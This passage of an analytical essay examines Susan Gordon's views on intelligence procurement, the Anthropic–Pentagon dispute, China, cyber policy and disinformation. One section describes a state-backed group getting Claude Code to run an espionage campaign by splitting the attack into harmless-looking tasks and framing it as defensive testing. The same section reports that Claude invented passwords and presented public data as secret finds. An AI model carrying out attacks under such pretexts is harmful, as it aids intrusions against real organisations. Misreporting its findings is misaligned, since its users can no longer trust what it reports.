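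She was just as critical of the government buyers. Senior leaders are further removed from building technology than their juniors, and they tend to see a new product only as added risk. She said a great idea on a leader's desk is "a horrible thing" because the leader doesn't know what to do with it. Even a willing leader usually controls only one part of the system. If an agency buys software that finds missiles faster but the reports still wait a week for approval, policymakers don't get the information any sooner.

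Gordon advises anyone proposing a new technology to begin with the outcome, then show how the proposal deals with the risks that led people to choose the old method. This is sensible because it takes the sceptics seriously. Her diagnosis fits what the panel found at the CIA in 2001.

Paying for outcomes is harder than Gordon allows, and it suits the collection and processing of data much better than analysis. A satellite company can promise an image within an hour and lose money if it fails. But no vendor can promise that an assessment of a rival's intentions will be right, and years may pass before anyone knows. An agency that tried to pay for correct assessments would probably end up paying for something it could count, such as the number of reports.

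### Companies as national-security decision makers

While still in office, Gordon argued that government should sometimes support companies, as well as being supported by them. In The Cipher Brief's *5 Questions for PDDNI Susan Gordon*, she said rivals were attacking American companies directly. Companies would therefore have to take more responsibility for protecting themselves, she said, and intelligence agencies should give them the information to do it.

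In 2023 Gordon said that companies already make national-security decisions, mostly without noticing. A company does so when it takes money from an investor who wants to shape it, moves production abroad, or fails to protect its data. Her main example was the telecommunications firms that left the low-profit baseband business for efficiency, which China then took over. She wondered whether they would have made the same choice if they had considered security. They might not have, but considering security would not have made the business more profitable. Either shareholders or taxpayers have to bear the loss, and Gordon did not say which.

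The interviewer also asked about Starlink, the SpaceX satellite internet service that Ukraine came to rely on after Russia's invasion. Gordon replied that some large companies are among the biggest non-state actors. She wanted them to recognise their role and governments to follow the rule that "one is none". A government that depends on one supplier has no secure supply, because the supplier may decide to stop. The rule is sound but expensive, since the government must keep a second supplier in business even when the first is better.

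### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon broke this rule with AI. Until early 2026, the only AI system that could run in its classified cloud came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had largely solved the problem of use that Gordon described. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, conceded that Anthropic was "deeply embedded" in the department and that its competitors had been less aggressive in sending engineers to work with customers.

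Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that new contracts permit "all lawful use". That same month US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but the Pentagon took it as a sign that the military might lose access to Claude.

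On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to accept unrestricted use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later but offered to help move the work to another supplier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. President Trump then told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which bars contractors from using Claude in their military work, and Anthropic sued.

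Michael worried about a next operation in which "some refusal happened" and left troops in danger. He also feared that a rogue developer could corrupt the model. *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) sets out the administration's further argument that Anthropic, by insisting on its exceptions, was making military policy in place of the government and the American people. This argument has force because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander can't negotiate with a supplier in the middle of a battle.

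Anthropic was willing to do military work, and Claude was already helping with intelligence analysis and planning, but the company thought it too unreliable to choose targets without a human. Its case on surveillance depends on a gap in the law that Stephanie Pell, a fellow at Brookings, explained in its *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026). The law limits how agencies collect information about Americans but does not stop them from buying it from data brokers. AI can combine purchased location records with other data to identify people and work out their daily movements. "Lawful use" could therefore include much of what most people would call mass surveillance. Anthropic had also negotiated its limits in an earlier contract, so the Pentagon was the side that wanted to change the terms.

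The label drew wide criticism. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Pell said the government had apparently never used this power against an American company. Former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the label "a category error" in a letter to Congress, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026). Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who sits on the board of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, also objected. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said, according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026).

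Gordon did not sign the letter. She discussed the dispute in three podcast episodes in February and March. The notes to one of them, Understandable Insights' *The Framework Without The Foundation*, describe the dispute as an example of leaders putting off the hard work of governance. Those notes don't attribute a judgment of either side to her. The analysis below applies her argument to the case and does not report her opinion of it.

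The rule that "one is none" explains the Pentagon's alarm very well, and Michael sought the same remedy. "I need redundancy," he said, and the Pentagon brought in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI and sought to add Google. But the rule is a reason to add suppliers, so it doesn't justify the designation, which removed one. If the Pentagon could not accept Anthropic's terms, it could have stopped buying, which is the safeguard Gordon offered the CIA's sceptics. Michael also feared a rogue developer, but any AI company might employ one, so that fear doesn't justify singling out Anthropic either.

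Redundancy protects a buyer if one company fails or refuses, but not if all of them refuse the same thing, a case Gordon's rule does not cover. Ma reports that OpenAI reached a deal similar to Anthropic's, although outsiders disagree about how firm the limits in OpenAI's deal are. If they are firm, the Pentagon has more suppliers but much the same restrictions.

Gordon's wish that companies would recognise their role in national security is less convincing. Anthropic did recognise its role, and the Pentagon punished it for the decision it made. Gordon's examples are of companies that never thought about security, so they don't show how to handle a company that has thought about it and disagrees with the government. The fairest division is for companies to decide what they will sell, the Pentagon to decide whom it will buy from, and Congress to decide which uses of AI are lawful. Pell and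 the signatories of the letter all wanted Congress to act.

By 29 April the White House was retreating from the ban, according to a podcast listed in *Government AI Policy and Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic's engineers also reportedly worked at the NSA, which suggests that at least one agency still wanted the company's best model.

### Rules for AI

Gordon thinks AI needs controls and that government should set them. She told the United States Studies Centre that when government failed to act on harmful content and left it to Facebook and Twitter, the companies tried to do something good but started down a slippery slope. She likes what Europe and Australia are doing, though she doesn't agree with all of it, and doubts their models would transfer easily to the US. The US Constitution limits the government rather than the people, so companies go as far as the law allows, and Americans are wary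 of any rule that touches speech. She therefore also asks companies to refrain from some things the law allows.

Gordon's doubts about regulation are strongest where it concerns content. The American attachment to free speech is a much weaker objection to a rule that makes a company test its model before selling it to a hospital, because that rule would not restrict anyone's opinions.

When asked to choose between national security and privacy, Gordon, a career intelligence officer, said she would choose privacy "every day of the week and twice on Sundays", though she admitted that this might be glib. In the same answer she widened national security to include democracy and everyone's freedom of action. Under that definition privacy is part of security, so the two conflict less. The ranking matters more when an agency wants to buy data about Americans. Gordon has urged agencies to use far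 more public and commercial information, but if privacy comes first, they should leave some data alone even when the law lets them buy it.

Gordon also said in 2019 that government was better placed than companies to deal with the ethics of AI. But in 2026, a company defended a limit on surveillance that a government department wanted removed. Her claim is easier to defend if "government" includes Congress and the courts as well as the agencies that use the technology.

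The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on deregulation to keep the United States ahead. Gordon and her co-host discussed the plan that month in the Understandable Insights episode *Algorithms and AI Action Plans*, along with bias in AI systems and the balance between federal and state control. The episode notes describe the plan's strategic effect as an open question and do not include Gordon's view on whether federal or state government should be in charge.

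In May 2026, Understandable Insights' *Better Questions* gave listeners four questions for judging such plans themselves: what problem is actually being solved, what must be true for the solution to work, what incentives drive people's behaviour, and what second-order effects will follow. The hosts applied them to robotaxis and to the gap between impressive AI demonstrations and everyday adoption.

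The questions would be just as useful to a government buyer. When the Pentagon put Claude on its classified systems, it assumed that it would always have access, and Anthropic assumed that the limits it had negotiated would still hold after a change of policy. Neither assumption was safe, and both would have been easier to examine before the software became so embedded that the Pentagon needed six months to remove it.

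## Competing with China and resisting disinformation

### Staying ahead without decoupling

Gordon opposes decoupling, the cutting of trade, research and supply links between the US and Chinese economies. She told the United States Studies Centre that American technology needs "global participation" to stay vibrant, and that researchers and companies need to be free to compete. She thinks the United States keeps its lead by inventing things and would invent less if it cut those links.

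She also wants invention to be directed at a goal. Asked about AUKUS, the pact under which Australia, Britain and the United States share work on advanced technology, she compared it to the Moon landing. That goal, she said, forced engineers to solve hard problems and produced Tang and Velcro along the way, but making Tang and Velcro would not have got anyone to the Moon. (Both products predate the Apollo programme, but her point still holds.) Each ally is now developing its own technologies, and Gordon thinks these will not combine without a common framework for sharing them.

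In office, Gordon firmly opposed the use of 5G mobile network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that were undercutting their competitors' prices. She told The Cipher Brief that Beijing can compel its companies to hand over data that crosses their equipment, so the equipment is a risk even if nobody finds a hidden flaw in it. She wanted allies to build "clean" networks without it. But she expected remote and poorer places to buy it anyway, and said intelligence agencies must prepare for "dirty" networks that a rival may have compromised. An August 2025 episode of Understandable Insights covered Chinese hacking and "zero trust", a design that suits dirty networks because it checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside.

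These aims conflict. An open research community hires Chinese scientists and publishes results that Chinese companies can read, while strict protection of intellectual property would keep some of those scientists out and some results secret. Gordon's premise that Beijing can compel any Chinese company makes the conflict worse, because the argument against Huawei then seems to apply to every Chinese partner. Advocates of stricter separation can add that Washington will not know in advance which link Beijing means to exploit.

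Dependence on Chinese trade is another reason for separation, and Gordon has endorsed a version of this argument. She and Michael Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired a Council on Foreign Relations task force on Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. The task force's report, *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era* (2023), rejects the idea that a "silicon shield" protects the island. The members found that China's need for Taiwanese chips would make a war more expensive but would not rule one out. They worried more that countries with close economic ties to China would hesitate to help Taiwan. They therefore recommended spreading critical supply chains across more countries, making chip production more resilient and helping Taiwan depend less on Chinese trade.

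Several members qualified the report in additional views. Paul Heer thought it put too much weight on military deterrence and too little on credible reassurance to Beijing. Ivan Kanapathy and Matthew Pottinger, by contrast, thought Beijing treats reassurance as weakness. Patricia Kim thought the report neglected how much China would lose by attacking, including its economic ties with the advanced economies. Her objection bears most directly on decoupling, because full decoupling would impose much of that loss in advance and leave China with less to fear from a war.

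Gordon can consistently welcome shared research and oppose dependence on a supplier if she judges each link with China by what it allows China to do. A published paper gives Chinese readers only its contents, but a network built on Huawei equipment depends on Huawei for years of repairs and updates. A country with only one supplier of a vital part may also lose access to that part in a crisis. This test is harder to apply to goods that China cannot yet make well and would use to catch up, especially AI chips.

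### Selling chips and buying Intel

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to resume some sales to China. Gordon and her co-host discussed the pros and cons that month on Understandable Insights, but the show's notes don't include a verdict from her. Her principles can support either side. Sales to China help pay for American research and keep Chinese developers accustomed to American products. But if Beijing can compel any company, a chip sold to a Chinese business is also available to the Chinese army. The argument against sales seems stronger as long as Chinese laboratories are short of computing power.

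Washington has since both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. In November it acted against Chinese laboratories' use of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which had spared them from importing any. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Congress was still considering tighter controls in early December.

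Losing those overseas chips would probably slow Chinese AI development. The Business Times (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the chips entirely. That is a long delay in such a fast-moving field, and it is evidence that selective controls can work without a general break in trade.

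In August 2025 the administration also intervened at home, buying about 10 per cent of the American chip manufacturer Intel for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded Intel most of that money as grants. The notes to that month's episode of Understandable Insights mention the risks of "aligning industrial policy and market forces". Gordon had left open who pays to keep a strategic business at home, and in this case taxpayers do. The purchase also fits her rule that "one is none", since it supports an alternative to Taiwan's factories. But the government now owns part of a company whose exports it licenses and whose rivals it regulates, so it has a reason to favour Intel even when a competitor makes the better chip.

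### Cyber attacks short of war

Around 2012, officials in Washington feared a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", a computer attack that would kill people and wreck infrastructure, but none came. Gordon and Rosenbach (2022) argued in the Foreign Affairs article *America's Cyber-Reckoning* that ordinary deterrence would probably have prevented such an attack anyway, and that the American strategy was failing for other reasons.

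In an NPR interview, KUER's *How the U.S. can be better prepared against cybersecurity threats* (2022), Gordon said the government had divided the world into war and peace and built military structures for war. She said its adversaries operated between the two, mostly against targets the government did not control. Her examples were SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers used to enter other organisations; the Colonial Pipeline, which criminals forced to shut in 2021; and the city of Atlanta.

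Her main remedy is an independent body that would look to the private sector to work out common cybersecurity principles, then measure and enforce compliance. Gordon's model is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress created after the crash of 1929 and which looked to the private sector for common accounting principles. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because accountants do not face opponents who study the rules to get round them. A fixed standard would help most against cheap, familiar attacks. It would also create demand for the kind of measurement sold by SecurityScorecard, where Gordon is a director.

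Gordon also wanted the government to name attackers quickly, even when that caused diplomatic trouble. She said companies would be more willing to admit breaches if officials were open themselves, and that attacks of a given type had declined after prompt exposure. When the interviewer raised privacy, she defended the FBI's practice of removing foreign malware from private servers, saying that speed matters and that the bureau had stayed within the law.

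Six months later, a Council on Foreign Relations task force published a broader critique, *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (Fick, Miscik and colleagues, 2022). Gordon was neither a member nor an observer of the task force, and the "Gordon" on the cover is Gordon M. Goldstein, the deputy project director. Her connection to the report is an endnote that cites her article for a quotation about Russian information warfare.

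The task force declared the era of the global internet over. Successive administrations had promoted an open network, and the Obama administration alone spent over $100 million on encryption and tools against censorship, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Divided Internet*. More governments nevertheless block content and force companies to store data locally, and the members thought Washington could not reverse this. They agreed with Gordon that most attacks fall below the threshold of armed force, and that the United States had failed to impose consequences on attackers. But they found that indictments and sanctions had not stopped state-backed hackers, which suggests that naming the culprit achieves less than she hoped.

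Fick and colleagues recommended building a coalition of trusted partners around a digital trade agreement, with privacy rules compatible with Europe's. They chose trade because a coalition of democracies looked too narrow. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had stayed out of a 2022 declaration on the internet's future. Fick and colleagues also wanted more disruptive operations against attackers, combined with public promises not to attack elections or financial systems, and talks with adversaries about keeping hackers away from nuclear command systems. At home, they wanted incentives for internet and cloud providers to clean up malicious activity on their networks.

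Nobody dissented, but two additional views qualified the report. Joseph Nye, joined by two other members, thought the report could go further on norms, since even enemies have a selfish interest in protecting the internet's core infrastructure. Neal Pollard, joined by one of the same members, pointed out that most cybercrime does not threaten the country's territory or political system. He accepted the label "national security threat" only because a fragmented internet lets hostile governments shelter the criminals.

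Later events support Gordon's emphasis on defence. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* treats Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation inside American telephone networks, as a sign that the United States has fallen behind, with most critical infrastructure unprepared. Striking back is a poor substitute for defence because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, each operation needs its own way into its target, and China leaves few. One reason is that China has replaced foreign technology with its own, so decoupling deprives American spies of access as well as American companies of sales. A critique in War on the Rocks praises the administration for stressing resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover, but argues that its policy choices threaten to undermine the strategy.

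### The line between spying and theft

In May 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, President Trump talked to Fox News about protecting American companies. "We do things, and they do things, and that's the way it is," he said. Raw Story's *'Like we've changed sides'* (2026) reports Gordon's reply on the television channel MS NOW. She said that all nations spy, but American law draws a "bright line" between government and private business, and US agencies do not enter Chinese companies to steal their intellectual property. Chinese law requires citizens and companies to hand over data on request.

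Gordon is right that American and Chinese spying differ, but she misidentified the difference. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed in 2014 that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. American officials maintain that they spy on foreign companies for security and do not pass secrets to American competitors, so the difference lies in the purpose of the theft. Xi accepted that distinction in 2015, when he and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own businesses. Three years later US prosecutors charged hackers linked to China's security ministry with such theft. Gordon's contrast between the two legal systems also needs qualifying, because American law can compel companies to hand over foreigners' communications. But an American company can fight its government in court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's "supply-chain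 risk" label.

Gordon worried most about how Trump's remark affected allies, for whom, she said, it was "like we've changed sides". Fick and colleagues had concluded that norms unite friends more effectively than they restrain adversaries. If so, the remark probably changed little in Beijing, and the harm was to relations with allies, as Gordon feared.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude

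Anthropic detected a new kind of cyberattack in September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

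The operators divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as a secret discovery, so the operators still had to check its results.

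Gordon and her co-host discussed the case in *Leaky Systems*, an episode of Understandable Insights. According to the episode's notes, the real risk is "intent plus AI scale." That seems right, since the techniques were ordinary and only the small number of people needed was new. They also compared open and closed AI models. Anthropic caught the group because Claude runs on the company's own computers, where staff can see suspicious use and close accounts. Nobody can monitor a model this way once attackers have downloaded it and run it themselves. Gordon's case for openness is therefore weaker for the most capable models than for research in general.

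### Why a fake can fail

Fick and colleagues also concluded that the United States can no longer treat hacking and information operations as separate fields. Gordon thinks open societies are especially vulnerable to information operations because their people tend to trust the information that reaches them.

Gordon told the United States Studies Centre that intelligence agencies nevertheless have an advantage, because disinformation tends to be "single modal". A forger can make a convincing video, but it is much harder to fake all the other evidence to match. If a video shows a general surrendering in a certain city this morning, analysts can compare it with satellite images, the weather, intercepted calls and the file's metadata. If a fake had an even chance of passing each of five independent checks, only about 3 per cent of fakes would pass them all.

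The phrase "single modal" is now outdated. OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, generates video with matching speech and sound. The following month, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked it for videos of 20 false claims, and it produced videos for 16 of them. But such a generator still can't change where a real general is or alter someone else's satellite image, so Gordon's underlying argument still holds for fakes of events that did not happen.

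Checking an image against other signals helps less when the picture is fake but the event is real. After Nicolás Maduro's capture in January 2026, fake photographs of his arrest spread before an authentic one appeared, according to The Guardian's *AI images of Maduro capture reap millions of views on social media* (2026). Other signals would have confirmed the capture, and a hurried analyst might have taken that as evidence that the pictures were real.

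The method also requires time and other data, which the target of a fake often lacks. In July 2025 the State Department warned that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempts failed. Someone who hears a familiar voice in a private message has no satellite image to compare it with, so the best defence is to call back on a known number.

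### Publishing intelligence early

Detecting a fake is useful only if people believe the correction. Gordon argued that once the public has accepted a false image, a slow and distrusted government will struggle to change people's minds. She therefore wants agencies to release what they know before the false version appears.

Gordon said the agencies learned gradually to share what they knew with the public. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, they struggled to explain themselves because they were so used to saying nothing. In 2014 the NGA released images and maps to help contain Ebola. The agencies published their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election because Americans had been its target. In 2018, after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, was poisoned, they revealed that Russia had used an advanced nerve agent because they saw no other way to stop Russia's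 competing account. In 2022 they disclosed Putin's plans for Ukraine.

Only Ukraine fully supports the case for disclosing intelligence before an adversary acts, and even there disclosure did not stop the invasion. Skripal was already in hospital when governments accused Russia, and the election assessment appeared in January 2017, two months after the vote. That assessment did not end the argument, and Russia's motive was later disputed.

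Early disclosure is also dangerous when the intelligence is wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, presented American intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the United Nations. It proved wrong, which damaged trust for years. Releases can also expose sources, and an administration may publish only the findings that suit it. The policy therefore depends on the independent analysis that Gordon insists on. If officials fear for their jobs, as some reportedly did during the ODNI cuts, allies have less reason to believe what Washington releases.

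### Gordon's remedies

To resist disinformation, Gordon would start with government, which she says can earn trust by saying more true things and acting less in its leaders' own interest. She also wants more civic education, better critical thinking and technology that can verify what is true. She asks citizens, like companies, to recognise that their choices, including what they believe and pass on, affect national security.

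Trustworthy government is the most important item and the slowest to achieve. Gordon's advice on critical thinking is weaker. She said that "the truth has its own sound" and that a claim that seems impossible is usually false. That rule helps people spot crude lies, but good forgers aim for what their audience already finds plausible. The rule might also have led readers to reject the real news on the morning of Maduro's capture.

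Government can also disrupt the people behind a campaign. Fick and colleagues cite a US Cyber Command operation that blocked a Russian "troll factory" from the internet on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, when Gordon was in office. This kind of operation can interrupt a campaign around a vote, but the operators can return afterwards.

AI makes their return easier. In August 2025 Understandable Insights covered China's AI influence operations and the "commoditization" of such work. Researchers at Vanderbilt University had just described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that used AI to profile people and write messages suited to each one. The company had collected data on at least 117 members of Congress.

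Gordon's method of detection does not fit this kind of campaign very well. When an invented neighbour complains about prices, the sender may be the only false part of the message, leaving no false statement or forged image for analysts to compare with a satellite picture. Analysts can still look for conflicting signals, such as a supposedly Ohio-based account that is active only during Beijing's working hours, but social media companies hold most of those records.
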